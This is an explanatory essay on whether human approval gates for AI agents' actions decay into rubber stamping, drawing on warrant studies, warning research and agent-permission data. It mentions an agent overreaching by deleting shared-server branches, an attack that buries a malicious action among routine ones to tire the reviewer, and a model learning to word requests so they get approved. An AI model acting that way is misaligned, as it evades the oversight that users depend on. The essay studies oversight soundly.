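# Does mandatory human approval of AI agents' actions decay into rubber stamping?

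## What prior approval is and how rubber stamping can be recognised

Prior approval is a rule that an action may not go ahead until someone else agrees to it. Police officers usually need a judge's signature before they search a house, and medical researchers need a committee's consent before they recruit patients. Many AI agents now work under the same rule. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by using software tools to take actions such as running commands, sending files or spending money. An approval gate holds back such an action until a reviewer agrees to it. Critics of courts, committees and agents complain that the reviewer ends up approving whatever arrives, which is what people usually mean by rubber stamping.

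For example, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission to run a project's tests. Anthropic's documentation reproduces the message that appears, which is called a permission prompt. It has the title "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands), the description "Run the test suite", and the command itself, `npm test`. Below these are the question whether to proceed and four possible answers. The user can say yes, say yes and stop further questions about commands that begin with `npm test`, say yes and hand later decisions to an automatic check, or say no. The agent, which asks for approval, is the applicant, and the user, who approves or refuses, is the reviewer.

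Older institutions have the same two roles. A US police officer who wants a search warrant swears to a written statement of facts, called an affidavit, and a judge or magistrate decides whether those facts justify the search. In a 1948 passage quoted at the start of *Unwarranted Warrants?*, an empirical study of warrants in the Harvard Law Review, Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court wrote that the protection lies in having a "neutral and detached magistrate" draw the conclusions, rather than the officer competing to solve the crime. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules in secret on the US government's requests to monitor suspected spies and terrorists. Research ethics boards review plans for studies on human subjects before the studies begin. All of these reviewers depend heavily on what the applicant chooses to write down. The user of an agent depends on the agent's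 account in the same way, but is much less detached than a magistrate, because the user's own work stops until they respond to the prompt.

### Who requires approval, and of what

The maker of the product usually decides which actions need a person's approval. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask people to approve individual operations as they come up. Practice varies even within one company. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked them to approve every action that fell under a permission setting, and they found no way to turn this off. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, gave them no chance to approve or refuse anything.

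By default, Claude Code used to ask before it ran commands or modified files. Since 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of its subscription plans have started in a mode where a second AI model allows or blocks actions without asking a person. Later versions extend this default to interactive sessions on every plan. Users can switch back to approving actions themselves, so human approval in Claude Code is now mostly opt-in.

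An employer's administrators can impose settings that developers cannot override, including one that disables the automatic check and one that disables the mode in which Claude Code skips its prompts. According to Anthropic, sessions in organisations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health data, still start in the mode that asks for approval unless another setting changes this.

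Some laws also require human review. California's No Robo Bosses Act, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027, covers decisions about workers rather than commands on a computer. It forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output before anyone acts on it, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). The article asks what such a decision amounts to when the person can check the system only against its own numbers. China's internet regulator addresses agents directly, and Forkast reports that it requires developers to sort an agent's decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those that the agent may make alone.

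Gates also differ in what the reviewer approves. A yes to `npm test` covers one action. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent may explore but not edit the user's code, and then presents a written plan. A yes to the plan releases a series of edits, which the user can review one by one or leave to the automatic check. The answer "don't ask again" creates a standing rule, a decision made in advance to allow, ask about or forbid a class of actions. Claude Code saves the rule and applies it in future sessions on the same project. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a general design that applies rules that forbid first, then rules that allow, and shows a person only the actions that neither covers. Anyone who quotes a figure about approval needs to say which of these it covers, since by Anthropic's count Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3%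 of permission prompts.

### The approval rate

Arguments about rubber stamping tend to start from the approval rate, the share of requests that the reviewer approves. This rate is often very high: 97% for permission prompts in Claude Code, and over 98% for the Utah warrant applications studied in *Unwarranted Warrants?*. How alarming a high rate is depends on how many of the requests should have been refused.

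Let *h*, the prevalence, be the share of requests that are harmful or unjustified. With agents, many of these are overreach, in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from its incident log. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program's code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Let *c*, the catch rate, be the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses, and let *f*, the false-refusal rate, be the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer refuses.

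Out of *N* requests, (1 − *h*)*N* are acceptable, and the reviewer approves a share 1 − *f* of them. The other *hN* are harmful, and the reviewer approves a share 1 − *c* of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by *N* gives the approval rate *A*:

*A* = (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) + *h*(1 − *c*)

Suppose that 1,000 requests arrive and 10 of them are harmful, so that *h* is 0.01.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused (of 10) | Acceptable requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate | *c* − *f* |
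|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99% | 1 |
| Catches half | 5 | 0 | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| Never looks | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Refuses 1% at random | 0.1 on average | 9.9 on average | 99% | 0 |

One percentage point separates the perfect reviewer from the one who never looks. The reviewer who refuses at random has the same approval rate as the perfect one and stops almost nothing. Rearranging the formula shows why:

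*A* = 1 − *f* − *h*(*c* − *f*)

The reviewer's ability to tell harmful requests from acceptable ones affects the approval rate only through *c* − *f*, which the formula multiplies by *h*. When harmful requests are rare, even a complete collapse of review hardly changes the approval rate, and a slight change in *f* can hide the effect. Uncertainty about *h* makes the rate even harder to interpret. A perfect reviewer who faces 5 harmful requests in 1,000 approves 99.5%, the same rate as the reviewer in the table who misses half of the harmful requests.

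The approval rate becomes informative once there is independent evidence that bad requests are common. If a fifth of all requests were unjustified and the reviewer approved 98% of all requests, the reviewer could have refused at most a tenth of the unjustified ones.

### Telling review from rubber stamping

Rubber stamping, in the strict sense, means that the reviewer's answer does not depend on what a request contains. Such a reviewer refuses harmful requests at the same rate (*c*) as acceptable ones (*f*), so *c* equals *f*. This covers a reviewer who refuses at random as well as one who always approves. In substantive review, the answer depends on the content of the request and *c* is well above *f*, though there is no agreed threshold for how far above it has to be.

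The catch rate alone is not enough to show that people are checking, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) says that a test that counts only the errors people catch "rewards suspicion". Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, therefore report decisions on both unsafe and benign requests. They asked volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of them malicious. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the action, approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the benign ones. That puts *c* at 0.45, *f* at about 0.08 and the difference at about 0.37. The difference shows that these reviewers were not rubber-stamping, even though they approved more than half of the unsafe requests. They approved 73%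 of all requests, but with the same *c* and *f* they would have approved 91% if only 1% of the requests had been malicious.

A very different reviewer can have a similar *c* − *f*. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, illustrates its measures with a 99% hit rate and a 58% false-alarm rate, which means the overseer refuses nearly all wrong recommendations and more than half of the correct ones. Here *c* − *f* is 0.41, slightly better than in the volunteers' case, but few people would put up with such a reviewer for long. The study also records whether a refusal names the actual fault, because an overseer who suspects everything will refuse some wrong recommendations by chance.

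Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to the supervision of AI, goes a step further. It separates sensitivity, the ability to tell good from bad, from the criterion, which *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes as the threshold of evidence a person sets before deciding. Sensitivity is

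*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*c*) − Φ⁻¹(*f*)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Take a reviewer who refuses 10% of harmful requests and 0.1% of acceptable ones. The difference *c* − *f* is only about 0.1, which looks close to rubber stamping. But *d′* is about 1.8, against roughly 1.3 for the volunteers with the conventional prompt. This reviewer can see which requests are bad and seldom acts on it. Clearer prompts would probably help less than a greater readiness to say no. For the protection that the gate delivers, the plain rates still matter most, since nine in ten harmful requests get through.

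All of these measures require knowing which requests were harmful, which nobody reliably knows in ordinary use. Experimenters get around this by planting harmful requests. Anthropic, for instance, had a research vendor replace one permission prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' coding sessions with a clearly dangerous command. Experimenters can measure *c* from the planted commands, but they have to measure *f* from the harmless prompts around them.

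Where planting is impractical, the only signs are indirect, such as the time a judge spends on an affidavit, which *Unwarranted Warrants?* took from the computer records of Utah's warrant system. Staney (2026) writes in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that, under Colorado's new rules on automated decisions, an employer who wants to show that an AI score did not sway a hiring decision needs evidence about the time available to the person who made it, any other material they consulted and their power to overrule the score. These signs can rule out substantive review more easily than they can establish it, because nobody can review forty pages in four seconds, but someone who reads for an hour can still miss a false statement.

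### Three meanings of decay

People who say that approval decays may have any of three processes in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

One is a loss of attention within a session. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, when people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". In the company's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with fatigue but does not prove it, because *f* would also fall if reviewers still noticed the danger but had become more reluctant to interrupt the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

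A review body can also weaken over years without any individual getting tired. Caseloads grow, and members may come to value good relations with the applicants they see every week. Showing this kind of decay requires comparing the same body at different dates, because a low catch rate today could equally mean that the body never caught much.

Unlike a magistrate, users of agents can turn off the approval requirement. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that automatic approval had played a part in 80 of them. Some of these users had accepted the risk because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. They had stopped reviewing actions, which is different from reviewing them with worse judgement.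 The approval rate does not reflect this change, because it counts only the prompts that still appear. It may even fall if a user's standing rules allow all the routine commands and only unusual ones still prompt, although the user is then reviewing a smaller share of what the agent does.

These facts can lead to three views of mandatory approval. The first is that approval decays because users get used to the prompts and approve without scrutiny. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity have identified this as a core weakness of approval gates. The second is that a gate can work even if reviewers refuse almost nothing, because applicants who expect a review improve their bad requests or never submit them. The third is that people should be asked to approve fewer actions, with fixed limits and automatic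 checks handling more, so that human attention goes to the few actions that need it.

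## The view that approval decays

People who expect approval gates to decay point to reviewers' limited attention and their incentives. People stop noticing a message they have seen a hundred times, and reviewers often lose more than they gain by checking carefully. Both problems can affect diligent, honest reviewers. Much of the evidence comes from web browsers, baggage screening and courts, where people made repeated yes-or-no decisions long before anyone had to approve an agent's commands.

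### Habituation to warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something repeated. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) looked for signs of it in a field experiment that showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thought. Böhme and Köpsell suspect that years of such agreements had trained people to accept. Polite wording, and button labels that presented the choice as voluntary, made consent less likely.

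If habits transfer between messages that look alike, people may approve an agent's request to delete a database out of habit, because the prompt may have the same layout as one to run a test. But accepting terms without reading them is not necessarily a mistake. The experiment included no harmful requests, so it could not measure how often people would catch one.

Browser warnings come closer. A browser can show a full-page warning before it opens a suspicious site, and the user then turns back or clicks through. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded about 25.4 million such warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Some concerned malware (harmful software) or phishing (sites that trick people into giving away passwords). Others were SSL warnings, which appear when the browser cannot verify a site's identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's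 owner has just set it up badly. These are the shares of warnings that users clicked through:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Chrome users showed signs of fatigue with SSL warnings. The most common warning, for a certificate from an issuer that the browser did not trust, made up 56% of the total, and users clicked through it 81.8% of the time. Warnings for expired certificates made up 17.6%, and users clicked through those 57.4% of the time. Users also clicked through the common warning faster, about half of them within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. This fits habituation, but the two errors differ in other ways too. For example, an expired certificate may surprise people because the site used to work.

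The malware and phishing figures are evidence against the idea that decay is inevitable. The share of users who turned back ranged from 77% to 93%, and because nearly all of these warnings were correct, that share is roughly a catch rate. Earlier laboratory studies got much worse results, partly because they tested older designs and partly because some participants clicked through only to finish the experiment.

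Akhawe and Felt concluded that the design of a warning can strongly affect what people do. Extra clicks did not seem to matter, since Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one. The gap between the two browsers' click-through rates for SSL warnings overstates the difference in behaviour, because Firefox remembered a user's exceptions and Chrome did not. Someone who turned back from one faulty site and visited a second one nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Still, when Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. The new design used visual cues to promote the safe choice, so it may have led more users to turn back at false alarms as well as at real dangers.

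Almost every permission prompt is for a harmless command, so people learn from experience to ignore the prompts. Better design may not fix this. Malware warnings don't have the same problem, because people who see one are almost always in danger and learn to take the warnings seriously.

### Missing what is rare

Even a reviewer who looks at every request may miss a harmful one because harmful requests are so rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that radiologists and airport screeners show it too, and describes it as hard to reduce.

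One explanation is that people answer too quickly. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, food, clothing and birds. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of images with a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed | False alarms, no correction allowed |
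|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% | 0.70% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% | 0.06% |

When people could correct their answers, rarity had no statistically significant effect. Many of the misses were therefore slips by people who noticed the tool just after answering "absent". A user who approves a command and then spots the problem can correct the mistake only if the command has not yet run or its effects are reversible.

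The table also shows that false alarms fell along with catches as targets became rarer. For participants who could not correct their answers, the group averages give a *d′* of about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence. These people could tell tools from other objects equally well throughout, but they wanted more evidence before answering "present" when tools were rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. Rarity moved people's decision threshold by about 1.8 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

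A higher threshold can be sensible. Suppose that a reviewer wants to minimise the total cost of mistakes. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence would be if the request were harmful than if it were acceptable. The reviewer should refuse when this ratio exceeds

((1 − *h*) / *h*) × (cost of a wrong refusal / cost of a wrong approval)

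where *h* is again the prevalence. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 1 when half of the requests are harmful and 99 when 1% are. It returns to 1 only if a wrong approval costs 99 times as much as a wrong refusal. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless commands has learned a good deal about *h* and about the cost of interruptions, but perhaps nothing about the cost of a disaster.

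Harmful requests also come in many kinds, and each kind is rarer than harmful requests overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time. The rate was 27% for the 30 items that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A permission prompt usually shows one command rather than a cluttered picture, so these rates may not apply to approvals. But a user who has learned to watch for deletions could easily miss a command that uploads a password.

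### Pressures on the reviewer

Even an attentive reviewer may have reasons to approve a request. *Unwarranted Warrants?*, the study of Utah's search warrants, lists five things that influence judges besides the legal merits of an application.

The first is the applicant's motives. Police officers want their searches to go ahead, so they have reason to stress facts that support a warrant and leave out facts that weigh against it. Some also lie. After police shot Breonna Taylor in her Louisville home in 2020, investigations showed that officers had lied under oath to obtain the warrant, according to *Unwarranted Warrants?*.

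The hearing is also one-sided, because the person whose home the police want to search is absent and nobody argues on their behalf. The police regularly bring new applications to the same judges, so a judge who often refuses them has to go on working with them. The people who would benefit from a refusal may never find out about it.

Time pressure makes it harder for a judge to question what the officer has written. Judges have to fit warrant applications around their other work, often while an officer waits for the answer. The judge in the Taylor case reportedly signed five no-knock warrants in 12 minutes.

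Repetitive documents add to this. Affidavits for similar crimes tend to reuse the same paragraphs, so the few facts that matter are surrounded by text the judge has read many times. Even a judge who intends to read each affidavit carefully can become habituated.

The last influence is elections. A judge who must face voters may fear blame if someone commits a crime after the judge refuses a warrant. Approving an unjustified search is much less likely to lose the judge votes, especially if the search turns up nothing and nobody reports it.

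Judges do not necessarily give in to these pressures, although a median review time of three minutes in Utah is consistent with several of them. Most of the pressures also apply to people who supervise agents. A user does not answer to voters, but sees much the same prompt over and over and has no opponent to point out what is wrong with a command. Like the applicant, the user also wants the request approved, because they want the task finished.

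Judges and users get little feedback on their past approvals. A refusal has an immediate downside, since an officer objects or the agent stops work. The harm from a wrong approval may appear weeks later, or only to someone else. Meanwhile, every approval without visible consequences seems to show that checking was unnecessary.

More feedback would not necessarily help. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every image whether they had been right made the low-prevalence effect larger, probably because they were nearly always told there had been nothing to find. They also describe a breast-cancer screening experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer, the reverse of the usual effect. Reviewers may need feedback specifically on their misses.

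### When checking is not worth the cost

Reviewers can also lose control of decisions without being tired or under pressure. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. The manager in their model corresponds to the reviewer, and the subordinate to the applicant.

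Several actions are possible, and nobody can tell which are good without investigating. Some are so bad that choosing at random would be worse than doing nothing. The model uses these symbols:

- *B* is the value to the reviewer of the action that is best for them.
- *E* is the probability that the reviewer becomes informed and can identify that action.
- *g*(*E*) is the cost of becoming informed with probability *E*. It rises ever more steeply as *E* grows.
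- *e* is the probability that the applicant becomes informed. An informed applicant proposes the action that it likes best.
- *α* is the probability that the applicant's favourite action is also the reviewer's best one. If it is not, it is worth nothing to the reviewer.

An informed reviewer chooses the best action and gains *B*. An uninformed reviewer accepts whatever an informed applicant proposes, because the proposal is worth *αB* on average and doing nothing is worth zero. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The reviewer's expected payoff is therefore

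*U* = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

A small increase in *E* makes it more likely that the reviewer gains *B* for certain, but the reviewer would have gained *eαB* on average anyway. The benefit of further checking is the difference, *B* − *eαB*. The reviewer stops where this equals the marginal cost of checking, written *g′*(*E*):

*g′*(*E*) = *B*(1 − *eα*)

The reviewer therefore checks less as the applicant becomes better informed or better aligned with the reviewer. For example, if *B* is 100 and *g*(*E*) is 100*E*², then *g′*(*E*) is 200*E*, and the reviewer chooses *E* = (1 − *eα*)/2.

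Suppose a user works with a mediocre agent, with *e* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.6. The product *eα* is 0.3, so the user chooses *E* = 0.35. If a much better agent replaces it and *e* and *α* both rise to 0.9, the product becomes 0.81 and *E* drops to 0.095.

In this model, *E* is also the chance that the user stops a proposal they would not want, so the catch rate has fallen from 35% to 9.5%. But the user is better off, because the probability that they accept a worthless action, (1 − *E*)*e*(1 − *α*), falls from 13% to about 8%. The better agent makes fewer bad proposals, which more than makes up for the weaker checking. A falling catch rate can therefore be a reasonable response to a more reliable agent.

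That conclusion depends on treating bad actions as merely worthless. If a bad action instead causes the reviewer a loss *L*, the condition becomes

*g′*(*E*) = *B*(1 − *eα*) + *e*(1 − *α*)*L*

With *L* = 500, the user of the better agent chooses *E* = 0.32 instead of 0.095, but only if the loss falls on the reviewer. A judge who approves a police search does not live in the house being searched, and an employee who approves a command may not pay for the damage to the company's data. A reviewer who ignores other people's losses checks as if *L* were zero.

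The model also assumes that reviewers know how good the applicant is, but people often overrate machines. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system even when better evidence contradicts it, and it has the same effect as overestimating *e* or *α*. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out and followed its wrong recommendations when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. An agent's request is a recommendation, so a similar bias could lower the catch rate at an approval gate.

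### The effect of asking about everything

Aghion and Tirole list overload among the conditions that shift real authority towards subordinates, because a manager with too many decisions cannot investigate each one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated an approval gate with an overloaded reviewer and found that requesting approval for every action could be less safe than requesting it for only some.

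The simulation used 125 actions by programming agents, which Turan had labelled by hand. An automatic check gave each action a risk score. Actions below a chosen score went ahead without approval, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, *r*, depended on the number of requests so far, *ℓ*, and on a capacity, *C*:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

This reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first *C* requests. Each further request lowers the catch rate by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. If the capacity *C* is 25, the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th request and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

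Turan varied the score at which the gate required approval and recorded the share of dangerous actions that went ahead, whether the automatic check or the reviewer had let them through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that went ahead at that share | Dangerous actions that went ahead when the gate asked about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
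| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending too few actions to a human reviewer leaves dangerous ones to a weak automatic check, while sending too many uses up the reviewer's attention on harmless ones. An attacker could exploit this by burying one malicious action among many routine ones. When the simulated gate sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 routine actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 routine actions, after which its chance of success also rose.

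These results depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and did not fit to data on real people, as the paper states. If the reviewer's reliability stayed constant, asking about more actions could never let more dangerous ones through. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers after a break, and 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary use. The percentages are therefore not estimates for real users. The simulation shows precisely how extra questions could become a risk if attention falls, but only experiments with people can show whether it falls and how quickly.

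The problem may grow when one person supervises several agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of concern.

### Whether weak oversight is worse than none

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that ineffective human oversight does harm beyond wasting time. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, so the policies end up legitimising flawed systems. An agency can defend a controversial algorithm by pointing out that a person has the final say. Officials and vendors gain a false sense of security, and they can blame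 the person overseeing the algorithm when something goes wrong.

For agents, the argument is that a company might let an agent handle payments or delete records only because an employee has to click "approve" first. If the employee approves everything, the approval requirement has made the company less safe, because without it the company would not have let the agent do those tasks.

Someone who defends approval gates can reply that this depends on how much the gate catches and how far it changes what organisations allow. Suppose that a gate has catch rate *c*, and that because of the gate an organisation exposes itself to *m* times as many harmful requests as it otherwise would. The number that get through is then *m*(1 − *c*) times what it would have been without a gate. The gate reduces harm as long as

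*m* < 1 / (1 − *c*)

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw a conventional prompt had a catch rate of 45%. A gate that effective would still reduce harm if it led an organisation to tolerate up to 1.8 times as many harmful requests. At a catch rate of 5%, roughly what Anthropic found late in its testers' sessions, an increase in harmful requests of just over 5% would cancel the benefit.

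Green's remedy would allow human oversight, but agencies would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the oversight is effective. The public would review both before the agency could go ahead. The same demand would be reasonable for AI agents, particularly when a company cites human approval as its reason for giving them more power.

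## The view that a gate can work while refusing almost nothing

Green expects approval gates to make organisations tolerate more harmful requests. Defenders of gates expect fewer such requests, at least where applicants know that someone will review what they submit. In the condition *m* < 1 / (1 − *c*), *m* is the factor by which a gate changes the number of harmful requests, and defenders think it can fall below 1. If applicants drop half of their harmful requests because of the gate, *m* is 0.5, and the harm falls by half even if the reviewer approves every remaining request. Defenders also value gates because they put the applicant's reasons on record before the action and make someone answerable for it.

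### Requests that applicants never make

Bar-Gill and Friedman (2012), in *Taking Warrants Seriously*, begin by asking why the law ever requires permission in advance. The law usually punishes people after they do harm, but that works badly when wrongdoers cannot pay for the damage or the rules are vague. This is why doctors need licences and drug makers need approval before they sell a drug. Police searches have both problems, since officers almost never pay damages themselves and the law on searches is unclear. An AI agent has no money to lose, so the case for requiring approval in advance seems at least as strong.

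An officer who needs a magistrate's signature will try to predict what the magistrate will accept and will not submit the rest. Political scientists call this anticipated reaction. The officer also has to write down reasons that would persuade someone else, and may realise while writing that the reasons are poor. Bar-Gill and Friedman cite psychological research in which people who had to justify their decisions thought harder and showed less bias. They note that people already committed to a position tend instead to put the effort into defending it. A detective who is sure of a suspect's guilt may well do the same.

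Some field evidence supports this view. Van Duizend, Sutton and Carter (1984), in *The Search Warrant Process*, summarised a study of seven US cities and concluded that the warrant requirement made many officers more careful, partly because courts can exclude evidence from illegal searches. A supervisor or prosecutor usually reviewed applications before a judge did. Prosecutors seldom rejected one outright, but they asked for more information in about 10% of cases in one city and 33% to 50% in another, according to people who worked there. None of this appears in the judges' approval rate. Even *Unwarranted Warrants?*, which criticises Utah's judges, accepts that officers who expect real scrutiny will tend to apply only when they have an arguable case.

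### Why refusals say little about strictness

Suppose officers are considering 1,000 searches, and the strengths of their cases are spread evenly between 0 and 10. A magistrate approves every application at or above a certain strength. Officers know this threshold, and because applying takes some effort, they file only the applications that will succeed.

| Magistrate's threshold | Applications filed | Applications refused | Searches that officers abandon |
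|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (signs anything) | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (lax) | 800 | 0 | 200 |
| 8 (strict) | 200 | 0 | 800 |

All three magistrates approve every application they receive, although the strict one prevents 800 searches and the one who signs anything prevents none. The catch rate does not identify the strict magistrate either. If the law requires a strength of 5, the strict magistrate never receives an unjustified application and so has no catch rate.

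Real officers are less certain. Bar-Gill and Friedman imagine one who knows only that the threshold lies somewhere between 2 and 8, perhaps because the court assigns magistrates at random. If every value in that range is equally likely, an application of strength *s* within it succeeds with probability

*p* = (*s* − 2) / 6

Let *V* be the value of an approved search to the officer, and *R* the cost of a refusal, such as wasted time or a damaged reputation. The officer applies if *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, which means that

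*s* > 2 + 6*R* / (*V* + *R*)

With the same 1,000 possible searches, the results are:

| Cost of a refusal | Weakest case that officers file | Applications filed | Applications refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 800 | 300 | 37.5% |
| Equal to *V* | 5 | 500 | 75 | 15% |
| Nine times *V* | 7.4 | 260 | 3 | 1.2% |

The magistrates are equally strict in every row. The refusal rate falls from 37.5% to about 1% only because officers lose more when they are refused. The larger loss also deters them from requesting some searches that would have been justified, which Bar-Gill and Friedman call overdeterrence. If a strength of 5 is legally enough, officers in the last row give up 240 such searches.

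### Weaknesses in the deterrence argument

Deterrence depends on what applicants believe about the reviewer. If officers notice that magistrates have stopped reading applications, they will start submitting weak ones. Bar-Gill and Friedman reply that few magistrates would approve every application, and that random assignment would prevent officers from knowing who would review theirs. But Utah's courts do not assign warrants at random, and *Unwarranted Warrants?* reports that several officers there said they often held an application back until a more favourable judge came on shift. They anticipated the reviewer's reaction, as the theory predicts, but responded by finding an easier reviewer.

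Applicants may also avoid the gate. Van Duizend and colleagues were most struck by how rarely the police sought warrants. In one city, officers told them that 98% of searches took place with the resident's consent. A detective there explained that police could get consent by telling the resident that a colleague would stay in the house until they came back with a warrant. A gate that discourages weak applications may therefore lead police to carry out some searches by consent instead, with no prior review.

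Steinberg (2010), in *Zealous Officers and Neutral Magistrates*, gives a different explanation for good applications. He credits the training that police departments give their officers and the discipline that officers face when a court excludes their evidence. He has a low opinion of the magistrates, who he says routinely approve standardised applications within minutes. If he is right, most applications deserve approval for reasons other than the magistrate's review.

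### Whether an agent can be deterred

A gate deters an applicant only if the applicant foresees a refusal and would lose something by it. An AI agent can sometimes foresee a refusal, because a language model can take account of an earlier one in the same session, and the user can tell it in advance what they will not allow.

The agent seems to lose little or nothing by making a bad request, as in the row of the table where officers file the most weak applications. It has no career to protect, and in Claude Code it does not decide whether to ask for approval, because the prompt appears automatically when it issues a command. Deterrence is therefore a poor explanation for why Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts. More likely, most of the requests are harmless, users are not paying attention, or both.

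Training could supply the missing deterrent. If a developer penalised a model in training whenever people refused its requests, the model would probably learn to propose fewer actions of the kinds people refuse. But it could also learn to describe the same actions in ways that get them approved. Police officers seem to have learned something similar. In three of the seven cities, people told Van Duizend and colleagues that officers wrote affidavits with the minimum information needed to get a warrant, partly to give defence lawyers less to attack.

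The developer has a reason to improve the agent, because users who tire of refusing bad requests may switch to a competitor. But users also tire of approving good requests, which gives the developer a reason to remove approval prompts, as Anthropic did when it made its automatic check the default.

### Telling deterrence from inattention

Deterrence and inattention both lead to few refusals, but they look different when a reviewer's standards change. Suppose the lax magistrate in the first table raises the threshold from 2 to 8 without telling anyone. At first, officers still file 800 applications, and the magistrate refuses 600. Once the officers learn the new threshold, they file 200 and refusals return to zero. A temporary jump in refusals, followed by a lasting fall in applications, would be good evidence that applicants respond to scrutiny.

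In 1984, the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Leon* that courts no longer had to exclude evidence if the police had reasonably relied on a warrant that turned out to be defective. Uchida, Bynum and colleagues examined the ruling's effect on how police, prosecutors and courts handled warrants. If the risk of losing evidence had been holding back weak applications, more of them should have appeared after the ruling.

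Abandoned requests are another source of evidence. Utah's officers withdrew 3.9% of their first submissions before a judge ruled on them, and the US surveillance court has reported applications that the government modified or withdrew. Requests that never leave the applicant's office are harder to count; prosecutors in the seven cities, for example, kept no record of the applications they turned away. Planted requests, like those in Anthropic's experiment, avoid this problem by testing the reviewer directly.

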